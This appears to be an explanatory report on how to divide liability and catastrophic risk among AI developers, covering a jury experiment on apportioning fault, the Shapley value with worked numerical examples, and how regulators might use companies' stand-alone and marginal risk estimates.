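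Each participant divided the fault three times. In the first round, they could assign it to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, or the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Before the final round, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the effect of each answer.

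In the first round, 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. When they had to move that blame, much of it went to people rather than the company. One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the participant raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, but lowered the company's to 30.

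How common this was depends on where the blame should have gone. If the company ought to have taken over all of its AI's share, some of the blame went elsewhere in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should have grown in proportion, the figure is 27 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues give arguments for the first, stricter standard, for example that an employer is liable for an employee's entire share of fault, but they don't fully commit to it.

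When blame shifts to the user, the victim can end up with less money, because users are usually poorer than AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, so that the victim could collect the user's share from the company. Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise prefer proportional liability in negligence cases, already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI products released from 9 December 2026, also allows joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal would not help when all the misplaced blame goes to the victim, as it did in 24 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI.

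Under joint and several liability, jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim can collect everything from it. The experiment suggests that this is rare, but doesn't rule it out. Two participants who learned about the rule raised the company's fault from zero to 10 per cent. Telling participants about the rule raised the chance that they assigned the company at least 1 per cent of the fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. Nguyen and colleagues also tested three other rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change what the victim collects. Across all four, they found a small but statistically significant shift of 3.9 points in the victim's favour. The temptation could be stronger for real jurors, who deliberate together and see the injured person in court.

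The results are less encouraging about percentages of fault as a way to divide harm. Participants were fairly good at ranking parties. When they judged that one party had a clearer duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they assigned it at least as much of the fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. But when they judged two parties to be alike in these respects, the shares they assigned were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, so the same jury could easily make two equally careless developers pay very different amounts.

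Joint and several liability would protect the victim, but not the companies, from such errors. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant who is 1 per cent at fault could have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because it has much more money than the defendant who is 98 per cent at fault. They accept that their proposal could burden smaller AI companies and slow their work, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm would be worth it. However, their cases each involve one company and one user, while a catastrophe could involve several developers with billions of dollars at stake. Those developers would have strong reason to go back to court to dispute the key.

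## The Shapley value as a rule for dividing shared risk

A developer's stand-alone risk is the risk it would add if it were the only developer, and its but-for marginal is the risk it adds when all its rivals are present. For A, B and C, the stand-alone risks sum to 24 points and the but-for marginals to 3, but the total risk is 13. A regulator who divides the total using either measure has to scale the figures to sum to 13. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that also counts what each participant adds when only some of the others are present, and its shares sum to the total without scaling.

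### Averaging over every order

When developers enter an empty industry one at a time, A adds 9 or 10 points if it arrives before B and nothing if it arrives after. Shapley's solution was to give each party the average of what it adds over every possible order. Three developers can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
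| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 4.83 | 4.83 | 3.33 | 13 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley shares. A and B, whose but-for marginals are zero, together account for almost three-quarters of the risk. In the garden example, each open gate adds 28 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so Ann and Ben each get the average, 15 points.

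With more developers it is quicker to go through the groups than the orders. The Shapley share of developer i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of developers in S, n is the number in the industry, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no others, arrive before i. For A, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S is B alone, 1/6 when S is C alone, and 1/3 when S is B and C together. Multiplying each fraction by the risk A adds to that group gives A's share, which is 10/3 + 0/6 + 9/6 + 0/3, or about 4.83.

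### The four conditions

Shapley derived this average from conditions that a fair division might have to meet. A common modern version has four:

- *Efficiency*: the shares sum to the total risk.
- *Symmetry*: developers that add the same risk to every group get equal shares.
- *Null party*: a developer that never adds any risk gets zero.
- *Additivity*: a developer's share of two separate risks together is the sum of its shares of each.

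Shapley's "A Value for n-Person Games" (1953) uses only three conditions because it combines efficiency and the null condition into one. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, only one rule satisfies them all.

The example with 100 equally likely futures shows why. In nine futures, A's model and B's would each be enough for a catastrophe and C's would not. C gets none of that risk because its model adds nothing, and A and B must split it equally because their models have the same effect. In one future, any of the three models would be enough, so each developer gets a third of the risk. In three futures, only C's model would be enough, so C gets all of that risk. Additivity lets us sum each developer's shares over the futures. A gets 9/2 + 1/3 = 4.83 points and C gets 3 + 1/3 = 3.33, as before.

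Risk is harder to divide in some futures, such as one in which an attack needs C's model and either A's or B's. We can build that pattern from simpler ones by adding an attack that needs A and C to one that needs B and C, then subtracting one that needs all three. We split the risk from each simpler attack equally among the developers it needs, so C's share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and A and B each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The general proof uses the same method for any v.

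Efficiency is reasonable for a compensation fund that has to cover the whole loss. It is less obviously right as a moral judgement, because it assigns all 13 points to the developers and none to the terrorists who would use their models or the governments that failed to regulate them.

Symmetry seems hard to reject, but it depends only on how much risk each developer adds. If attackers always choose A's model over B's, A and B still get 4.83 points each. Baier and colleagues distinguish *forward* responsibility, which concerns a party's power over what might happen, from *backward* responsibility for something that has happened. Equal shares are a sensible measure of forward responsibility, since B's model is just as dangerous as A's, but they would be an unfair way to divide damages for an attack in which nobody used B's model.

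Under the null condition, if a fourth developer with a harmless model joined the industry, its Shapley share would be zero and the other shares would not change. Equal division would assign it 3.25 points. A and B do not qualify for a zero share, because each would add 10 points if it were the only developer.

Additivity lets a regulator divide biological and cyber risk separately and then add the results. This works for expected deaths but not for the probability of at least one catastrophe, because two independent 10 per cent risks combine to make 19 per cent, not 20. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that a condition called monotonicity can replace both additivity and the null condition. Monotonicity requires that a developer's share not fall if its additions to every group stay the same or rise. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry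 together.

Monotonicity implies that a developer's share never rises because it lowers its additions to every group. Suppose A's new safeguards prevent its model from causing a catastrophe in five of its ten futures, including the one it shares with C. The total and A's but-for marginal do not change, but A's Shapley share falls from 4.83 points to 2.5. B's rises to 7, because B's model is now the only dangerous one in four futures, and C's rises to 3.5. B could complain that its share rose although it changed nothing, but it also has more to gain from copying A's safeguards.

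### Substitutes, complements and thresholds

When developers are substitutes, the risk each one adds, in any order, is at least its but-for marginal and at most its stand-alone risk. Its Shapley share is the average of these additions, so it lies between the same limits. A's share of 4.83 is between 0 and 10, and C's share of 3.33 is between 3 and 4. C's Shapley share could not be as low as the 2.17 it got when risk was divided in proportion to stand-alone risk, because C adds 3 points even when both rivals are present.

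When the companies' risks are complements, the standalone risk becomes the lower limit on a company's Shapley share, and the but-for marginal becomes the upper limit. Suppose two companies each create a 3 per cent risk alone, but a 12 per cent risk when they race. Each company then has a but-for marginal of 9 percentage points and a Shapley share of 6.

The Shapley value can also divide the risk when the other two measures cannot. If any two of three developers are enough to create a 10 per cent risk, for example, every stand-alone risk and every but-for marginal is zero. But whatever order the developers are added in, the second one adds all 10 percentage points. Each developer comes second in a third of the orders, so the rule assigns each one 3.33 points.

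Sempere recommends the Shapley value over but-for impact for cases with several parties, though he admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". In his example, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2 and together do 10 million units of damage. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units of that damage, while but-for impact assigns each person zero.

### Mergers and the choice of parties

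If A and B merge, the new company adds 10 points when it arrives before C and 9 when it arrives after. Its share is the average, 9.5, and C's is 3.5. Before the merger, A and B together had 9.67 points and C had 3.33. The merger shifts only a sixth of a point to C, but it raises the but-for marginal from zero for A and B individually to 9 for the merged company.

A merger changes the shares much more when any two of three developers are enough to cause a catastrophe. The merged company can then cause one by itself, and C adds no further risk. The merged company's share therefore rises from 6.67 points, the total for its two parts, to all 10, and C's share falls from 3.33 to zero, even though no model has become safer.

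A developer can also reduce its share by splitting up. Suppose an attack needs models from both A and C, so that each gets 5 of the 10 points. If A divides itself into two laboratories with identical models, and the attack needs only one of them along with C's, C's share rises to 6.67. A's laboratories get 1.67 each, so A's total falls to 3.33. A regulator could prevent this by treating companies with the same owner as one party.

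Deciding which other parties to include is harder. If A and B are interchangeable and create a 10 per cent risk, they get 5 points each. But an attack also requires an attacker, and if the regulator includes him as a third party, he gets 6.67 points and A and B get 1.67 each. Developers could ask to include chipmakers and cloud providers on the same grounds, and each further necessary party would reduce the developers' shares again. Shapley's conditions determine only how to divide the risk among a given list of parties, so somebody has to choose the list first.

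### Damages and degrees of fault

In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), the economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez apply the rule to harms that several people caused. They argue that someone can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, and that the Shapley value measures that contribution.

In one of their cases, a bridge collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighs ten, one person has left six more units on the bridge, and two others have left three each. None of the three people is a but-for cause, because either the six units or the two threes would have been enough, with the train, to collapse the bridge. In another case, a fishpond becomes lethal at 75 units of poison, and three firms pour in 50, 30 and 30. The pond would have been safe without the 50 units but not without either 30, so only the largest polluter is a but-for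 cause. In both cases, the NESS test counts all three parties as causes, while the Shapley formula gives the largest contributor two-thirds and the others a sixth each. The formula therefore distinguishes a large contribution from a small one, which the NESS test does not, but it does not distinguish a large contributor who was necessary from one who was merely sufficient.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, consider injuries that happen one after another. Suppose a driver does £30,000 of harm to a pedestrian, a hospital's mistake adds £20,000, and a clinic's mistake adds another £30,000. The pedestrian would not have needed the hospital if the driver had not hit them, or the clinic if the hospital had not then made its mistake. Under the Shapley value, the driver bears the first £30,000 alone, splits the next £20,000 equally with the hospital,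 and splits the last £30,000 equally with the hospital and the clinic. In total, the driver pays £50,000, the hospital £20,000 and the clinic £10,000.

These shares respect two limits that Ferey and Dehez think any acceptable division should observe. No party or group of parties should pay less than the harm it would have done alone, or more than the harm its participation added. Both limits can hold for successive injuries because the parties are complements, but they cannot both hold for A, which would have to be assigned at least 10 points of risk and at most zero. This part of the rule's justification therefore does not apply to interchangeable AI models.

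The Shapley value ignores fault, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution gets the same share as a reckless one if their models are equally dangerous. Ferey and Dehez answer this objection by adding weights. If a judge thinks the driver is three times as much at fault as either the hospital or the clinic, the driver pays three-quarters of the damage the hospital added and three-fifths of the damage the clinic added. The payments become £63,000 for the driver, £11,000 for the hospital and £6,000 for the clinic. Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the two steps in the American Law Institute's Restatement, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

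When models are substitutes, the weights favor the company that is more at fault. Suppose companies A and B have interchangeable models, the total risk is 10 points, and A is three times as much at fault as B. The total equals A's 10 points plus B's 10, minus a 10-point overlap. The weighted formula splits the overlap three to one, so A gets 7.5 points of the deduction and B gets 2.5. That leaves A with a share of 2.5 points and B with 7.5. To avoid this, a court would have to apply the weights directly to each catastrophe that either model could cause, which would give A 7.5 points and B 2.5.

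Dividing damages by contribution can also encourage care. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the NESS test and the Shapley value both give injurers the best incentives, essentially because both fully compensate the victim. The paper favors the Shapley value partly because of the conditions it satisfies. After an AI catastrophe, full compensation could easily exceed what the responsible companies own, in which case this result would no longer apply.

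### Group blame, disease and bank failures

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, apply the Shapley value to a problem much like the one in which every developer has an excuse. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too. If we judge each fisherman by the difference he believed he could make, he bears almost no blame, although the group is plainly to blame.

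Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with groups. They measure a group's blame by how much it could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and reduce that blame if coordinating would have been difficult. They then use the Shapley formula to divide the whole group's blame among its members. If the fishermen were all alike and could easily have agreed on a limit, each would get about a hundredth of a large amount of blame. If no two of them spoke the same language, the group would have little blame to divide because coordinating would have been so difficult.

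In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a good bill, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that the committee could have put pressure on its members, and that changing her own vote would have cost her a further 2,000 units. Given her beliefs, the committee's total blame is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote would have cost only 500 units, her share would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have helped to put pressure on the others. By this reasoning, a developer that protects its own models well but does nothing to promote an industry agreement still bears a little blame.

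Some philosophers would refuse to divide the blame at all. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an argument by Cooper (1968), who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, with no ingredient supplying a particular fraction of it. If he is right about a case, the shares need not sum to the total, so efficiency fails. A court could still need to divide the blame to decide how much each party pays.

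Epidemiologists reached the same rule by studying prevention. When two risk factors interact, the benefit of removing one depends on whether the other has already been removed. In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed averaging each factor's contribution over every order of removal. Two years later, Mirjam Land and Gefeller connected this average to the Shapley value and its conditions.

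Lung cancer among asbestos workers illustrates the method. A 1979 study by E. Cuyler Hammond and colleagues reported about 11 deaths per 100,000 person-years among people exposed to neither asbestos nor cigarettes, 58 with asbestos alone, 123 with smoking alone and 602 with both. For people exposed to both, removing cigarettes would prevent 543 deaths and removing asbestos would prevent 479. Those figures sum to 1,022, far more than the 590 excess deaths from the two exposures combined. Averaging each exposure's contribution over the two possible orders attributes about 327 deaths to smoking and 263 to asbestos.

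Bank regulation offers a closer parallel to AI, since the parties are rival companies and the danger is a crisis they create together. In "Attributing Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions" (2010), Nikola Tarashev, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements treat banks as the parties and extreme losses across the system as the total to be divided. Each bank's share depends on its size, its own chance of failure and its exposure to risks that other banks also face. These factors reinforce one another, so a bank's share can grow faster than its size. The Basel surcharge cannot fully reflect this, because it adds up separate scores with fixed weights.

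Tarashev and his co-authors suggest using their method to set capital rules. Supervisors would then need to estimate how likely each bank is to fail and how closely the banks' fortunes move together. Market prices and past defaults provide some evidence about both, but an AI regulator has nothing comparable.

### Shapley values in AI risk research

AI researchers have started to divide risk in this way, but among risk factors rather than developers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and divides the increase in harm from AI among four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success, and the damage per attack.

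Because the four factors multiply, Murray and colleagues divide the logarithm of the harm. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the chance of success, expected harm rises eightfold, which is three doublings. The chance of success accounts for two of them, so it gets two-thirds of the increase. No factor contributed the most in all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute the most in any of them. Some shares were negative, in part because the estimates assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Most of the estimates came from language models acting as experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

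In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) divided risk among the actions of AI agents in simulated economies, markets and social networks. After an extreme event such as a market crash, they replaced some of the actions with safe ones, ran the simulation again, and measured how the risk changed. A few agents usually accounted for most of the risk.

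Tom Mulligan comes closer to dividing something among companies. In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, a post about his paper "What Do AI Companies Deserve?", Mulligan (2026) explains that he uses the rule to separate what AI companies contribute to their models from what others contribute, such as algorithms and training data. But he divides contributions to value for tax purposes, not contributions to danger. No published work seems to use the Shapley value to divide catastrophic risk among rival AI developers, so the shares for A, B and C illustrate a method that is apparently untested on the real industry.

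### Estimates for worlds that never existed

The Shapley formula uses the risk from every possible group of developers, and n developers can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups with at least one member. Five developers therefore require 31 estimates, and the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 would require 8,191.

The arithmetic itself is manageable. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) covers independent risks, where the formula simplifies to

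φᵢ = pᵢ ∫₀¹ Π (1 − pⱼt) dt,

with the product taken over all of i's rivals. To see why, let each developer arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1. When i arrives at moment t, each rival j has a chance t of being there already, and so a chance pⱼt of being there and triggering a catastrophe. The product is the chance that no rival has done so, and the integral averages it over all the moments at which i could arrive. For three devices with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of being hacked, the total risk is 72.2 per cent and the shares are 38.4, 23.1 and 10.6 points. The but-for marginals would sum to only 47.2. The work grows with the square of the number of parties, so a hundred is no trouble for a computer.

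If the risks are not independent, a researcher can sample some of the orders at random. Tang and colleagues used 20 actions in their accuracy tests, which can form about a million groups. A sample of 1,000 typically gave results very close to the exact ones. But they could rerun their simulation with any set of actions removed, and a researcher can't rerun the AI industry with a developer such as Google removed.

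The lack of evidence is a much more serious objection than the number of calculations. Ferey and Dehez point out that every v(S) describes a hypothetical situation except v(N), the harm that actually happened. Before a catastrophe, even v(N) is an estimate. The shares can also change considerably with assumptions that are hard to test. If five identical developers each have a stand-alone risk of 5 per cent and their risks are independent, the total is 22.6 per cent and each developer's share is 4.5 percentage points. With the shared flaw described earlier, the total falls to 9.7 per cent and each share falls to 1.9 points.

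A regulator needs fewer estimates if several developers are equally dangerous and interchangeable, because then only the number of them in a group matters. Six developers of two types, three of each, require 15 estimates instead of 63. If all the developers are alike, symmetry gives each an equal share, and the regulator only has to estimate the total. A regulator could also ask experts which models would be enough to cause a catastrophe in each of a few dozen scenarios, then use their answers to calculate the risk from every group. The result would be no better than the scenarios, but the experts would be answering questions about particular models and attacks instead of imagining thousands of alternative industries.

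Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, propose a rule that does not use hypothetical losses. They study supply chains in which one firm has to cancel a contract, which forces another firm to cancel one of its own, and so on. Each firm pays a fixed fraction of the loss that actually occurs. They suggest setting the fractions in advance according to how many of the possible chains each firm belongs to, which equals a Shapley value. AI developers could also agree on fractions before a catastrophe. But the supply-chain fractions come from a known network of contracts, and there is no such map of how AI models contribute to danger. A developer's fraction would also not fall when it became safer, unless the agreement provided for regular revisions.

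The Shapley value averages over every joining order to give each position equal weight. Another objection is that these orders are fictional, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic arrived in one actual order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, seems to invite this objection by describing the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". But the orders don't have to represent arrivals. If the developers instead leave a full industry one at a time, and each gets credit for the risk that disappears with it, the averages are the same, because every order of departure is an order of arrival in reverse. Still, a developer deciding whether to stop today faces one particular set of rivals, and an average over other sets doesn't show what would happen if it stopped.

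### Negative shares and careful developers

A developer that lowers the total risk can have a negative but-for marginal, and its Shapley share can be negative too. But under the Shapley value, identical developers that together create risk cannot all claim to make the world safer. In Polborn's example, three identical developers together create a risk of 6.1 per cent, although each has a but-for marginal of about −0.6 percentage points. The Shapley value divides the risk equally among them, so each gets a share of about 2 points.

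When the companies differ, a share can still be negative. In the earlier example of the careful and careless chatbot companies, there are 60 deaths when they split the users, 20 if the careful company has all the users, and 100 if the careless one does. The careful company adds 20 deaths if it arrives first and prevents 40 if it arrives second, so its share is −10. The careless company's share is 70, which exceeds the total of 60. A regulator that followed these figures would have to pay the careful company for being in the market. That might be a good subsidy, but it would depend heavily on the guess about where users would go.

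Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a better way to define a party's absence. Two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first would have had a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop and the second a 60 per cent chance. Mu and Najib suppose that an absent car does its best to avoid the crash, rather than that it is removed from the road. Even if both had braked, there would have been a 12 per cent chance of a crash, so only the other 88 percentage points are left to divide. The first car's share is 64 points and the second's is 24, because the first had the better chance of stopping.

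Under this definition no share can be negative, because a party that does its best never makes the harm more likely. Friedenberg and Halpern get the same result in a similar way, because a larger group could always do whatever a smaller one could. In the chatbot example, suppose that the careful company's safeguards are the best available. Twenty deaths would then happen even if both companies used them. The careless company's share is all of the other 40 deaths, and the careful company's is zero. This calculation doesn't require guessing where the users would go.

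The definition also addresses much of the complaint that the Shapley value doesn't account for how careful each company is. In the earlier example of three companies with equally capable models, the risk is 2 points if all have strong safeguards and 10 if any has weak ones. If all three have weak safeguards, each reports a but-for marginal of zero, because the risk would stay at 10 if it alone restored them. But weak safeguards at any one company are enough to add the full 8 points, so the Shapley shares are 2.67 points each. A company that restores its safeguards reduces its share to zero whatever its rivals do. If both rivals keep weak safeguards, their shares rise to 4 points each.

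A regulator would still have to decide what counts as doing one's best. In the example, it means using strong safeguards, which leave 2 points of risk that are not assigned to any company. If it meant not building the model at all, those 2 points would also count as avoidable, and even the most careful developer would be assigned a share of them.

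## Which number suits which decision

A's stand-alone risk is 10 points, its Shapley share is 4.83 and its but-for marginal is zero. All three figures are correct. They measure different things, so they are not competing estimates of how dangerous A is. A company or regulator can make a bad decision by using a correct figure to answer the wrong question.

### Four questions

| Question | Quantity | Points in the running example |
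|---|---|---|
| Should one developer act differently on its own? | But-for marginal | A 0, B 0, C 3 |
| Should several developers act together? | Joint but-for marginal | A and B 9, A and C 3, B and C 3 |
| Is the industry's risk acceptable? | Total risk | 13 |
| How should developers divide the cost? | Shares that sum to the total | A 4.83, B 4.83, C 3.33 |

Suppose a regulator has enough money to buy and close one developer. It should choose C, even though C has the smallest Shapley share, because closing C removes 3 points and closing A or B alone removes none. With enough money for two, it should buy A and B, which removes 9. It could not have worked this out by adding up figures for single developers. The Shapley shares of A and C sum to 8.17, but closing those two would remove only 3 points because B would remain. The but-for marginals of A and B sum to zero, although closing both removes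 9 points.

Developers considering an agreement also need the joint figure. If A stops alone, it gives up its business without lowering the risk. But it could make B a binding offer that either both stop or neither does. If B has a 20 per cent chance of accepting, the offer lowers the expected risk by 1.8 points, and A loses its business only if B accepts. A would see no reason to make this offer if it considered only its own but-for marginal.

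Using marginal risk to set a legal limit can be especially harmful. Suppose the law forbids any developer to add more than 1 point to the total. A and B comply without changing anything. C adds 3 points, so it has to improve or close, but even if it closes, 10 of the 13 points remain. A and B each comply only because the other is operating. If B went bankrupt while C was still operating, A's marginal risk would rise to 9 points, and A would be breaking the law without having changed its model.

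A regulator that wants to keep the total to 6 points has to either estimate the total or limit quantities that sum to at least the total. Shapley shares meet this condition, so a limit of 2 points on each of the three shares would work. But no company fully controls its own share. When A halves its stand-alone risk, B's share rises from 4.83 to 7, so B could exceed a limit of 5 because A became safer. A limit of 2 points on each stand-alone risk avoids this problem and, if the developers are substitutes, also keeps the total to 6. It is stricter than necessary, though. If A and B overlap completely, they could create 4 points each and C another 2 without taking the total above 6.

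Shapley shares are good for dividing a bill because they cover all of it. They are less reliable as a charge that determines who stays in business. Suppose A's and B's businesses are each worth 4 points of risk, both to their owners and to society. Closing both would be worthwhile, since it would remove 9 points of risk and lose 8 points of value. If each developer had to pay its but-for marginal, A and B would pay nothing and stay. If each had to pay its Shapley share, A would leave rather than pay 4.83, B's bill would rise to 9.5, and B would leave too. But if each business were worth 4.7 points, closing both would not be worthwhile, since it would lose 9.4 points of value to remove 9 points of risk, and the Shapley charge would still drive both out.

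### The dispute over Shapley credit

In "Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals", Sempere recommends the Shapley value for choosing what to do as well as for dividing credit. In one example, Alice and Bob can fund either a joint project worth 15 units of benefit or separate projects worth 10 units each. Each can claim all 15 units of the joint project as but-for impact, so if both want to maximise that measure, they will choose the joint project, producing 15 units of benefit instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each would get 7.5 units of credit for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they would choose the separate projects.

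The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this works only while both decisions are open. If Bob has already paid his half of the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by paying the other half or 10 by going elsewhere. Simply applying the Shapley value would still lead her to go elsewhere. Ord suggested treating settled decisions as part of the background and using the Shapley value only among people whose decisions are still "live".

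Suppose AI developer B has published its model's parameters and cannot take them back. If B's 10 points are counted as background risk, A's Shapley share of the remaining risk is zero and C's is 3, the same as their but-for marginals. If B has not yet published, it can still choose not to, so A has a reason to find out what the two could achieve together.

David Manheim defended the Shapley value in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, arguing that large charitable funders can't assume they move last, because they deal with each other repeatedly and adjust to each other's choices. AI developers are in a similar position, since they keep releasing new models and their written policies take rivals' conduct into account.

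Manheim's main example has three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed, so the three but-for values sum to 37.5 per cent of what a vaccine is worth, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. Manheim argued that if every team used the 12.5 per cent figure, all three might decline to invest in a vaccine that was well worth having. A commenter answered that 12.5 per cent is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try. If both dropped out, the remaining team would have a but-for value of 50 per cent.

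The same commenter pointed out that relying on the Shapley value can lead too many teams to take part. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One attempt brings an expected net gain of 2 units, two attempts also bring 2, and three bring only 1. With three teams available, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit. Because that is positive, all three go ahead if they compare it only with doing nothing. The third team's but-for value is −1, so it would correctly stay out if it used that figure instead. Vasco Grilo, who had worked out the Shapley figure, replied that real teams would also compare it with other uses of their money.

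Another critic objected that everyone's Shapley values sum to the total, so people who want the best total can compare totals directly and ignore the shares. People who maximise their own shares might do redundant work for the credit. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the "wrong tool" and edited the post. But he complained that telling people to model counterfactuals better is like telling them to get the correct answer, and doesn't help them cooperate.

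People who want to use the Shapley value may not have enough information to calculate it. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) accepts that the value could in principle measure the impact of aid whose benefits come in jumps, but argues that this requires far more information than anyone in aid and development ever has.

The critics are right that a person deciding what to do should compare outcomes, not credit. Sempere and Manheim are also right that people can end up with a poor result if each considers only what they can change alone. The joint but-for question addresses that problem directly, because answering it shows that Alice and Bob would gain 5 units if both switched to separate projects. A regulator also needs less information to answer it. The effect of A and B leaving together can be calculated from the total risk and the risk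 from C alone, whereas the Shapley shares require the risk from all seven possible groups.

### Estimating the total from company reports

If a regulator has only the companies' own estimates and knows that the companies are substitutes, it can use the stand-alone figures to place the total between 10, the largest of them, and 24, their sum. The but-for figures give only a lower bound of 3, their sum.

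Stand-alone risks and but-for marginals are much more useful together. Suppose A arrives first and adds its stand-alone risk of 10. B and C then add at least their but-for marginals of 0 and 3, so the total is at least 13. Suppose instead that A arrives last and adds its but-for marginal of 0. B and C together create at most the sum of their stand-alone risks, 14, so the total is at most 14. The regulator can repeat this with B and then C in A's place, and keep the highest minimum and the lowest maximum.

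The range of 13 to 14 is unusually narrow. For three identical developers with stand-alone risks of 10 and marginals of zero, the same method gives 10 to 20. Errors in the reports also widen the range. If each true figure for A, B and C could be anywhere from half to twice the reported one, the range becomes 6.5 to 28.

These bounds fail when the companies are complements. In the earlier example of an attack that needs models from two companies, a regulator that assumed they were substitutes would get a floor of 20 and a ceiling of zero, when the true total is 10. A regulator that knew they were complements could use the stand-alone sum as the floor and the but-for sum as the ceiling, but the resulting range of 0 to 20 is not much help.

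A regulator can sometimes detect complements by comparing each developer's stand-alone risk with its but-for marginal. A substitute never adds more risk alongside the other developers than it would alone, so a marginal above the stand-alone risk proves that the developers are not all substitutes. The regulator could detect the two racing companies this way, because each has a stand-alone risk of 3 points and a marginal of 9. But if any two of three developers are enough to cause a catastrophe, every company truthfully reports zero for both figures, whether the total risk is 1 point or 90. The regulator could learn the total only by studying the companies together.

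### Four reporting designs

A common baseline would at least make the companies' figures comparable. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose using the expected harm in a world without AI as the baseline for misuse. They compared the cyber policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that only Google DeepMind's threshold specified a baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also starts from a world without significant use of AI, but defines marginal risk as the risk added when all the attackers in a scenario make full use of AI. Its figure is therefore closer to a total for all developers than to any one company's contribution.

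The data for a no-AI baseline are mostly public, but they are poor. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if everyone agreed that a model raised this cost by 1 per cent, the estimated extra harm would still range from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

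Under this design, a company could not choose a flattering baseline, but it could exaggerate its access controls. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 if the company releases its model through a public interface and lower if it restricts access, and they say the evidence is weakest for this part of the method. A common baseline also does not correct for overlap, so the figures for A, B and C would still sum to about 24.

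If companies published stand-alone and but-for figures side by side, a regulator could calculate the narrower range. Each company has good access to its own model but has to guess at its rivals' safeguards, and it could lower its but-for figure by assuming those safeguards are weaker than they are. GovAI sees a similar "perverse incentive" in the escape clause of Anthropic's old policy, which rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small. The stand-alone figures limit the damage from this. If C falsely reported a marginal risk of zero, the range would widen to 10–14, which still includes the true total. Understating stand-alone risk is more harmful. If A and B each reported 5 instead of 10, the regulator would calculate a narrow range of 8 to 9, which excludes the true total.

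Honest companies could make the same mistake. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR had access to additional non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. The risk may still have been very low, but a regulator should expect some companies to be more confident in their estimates than their evidence allows.

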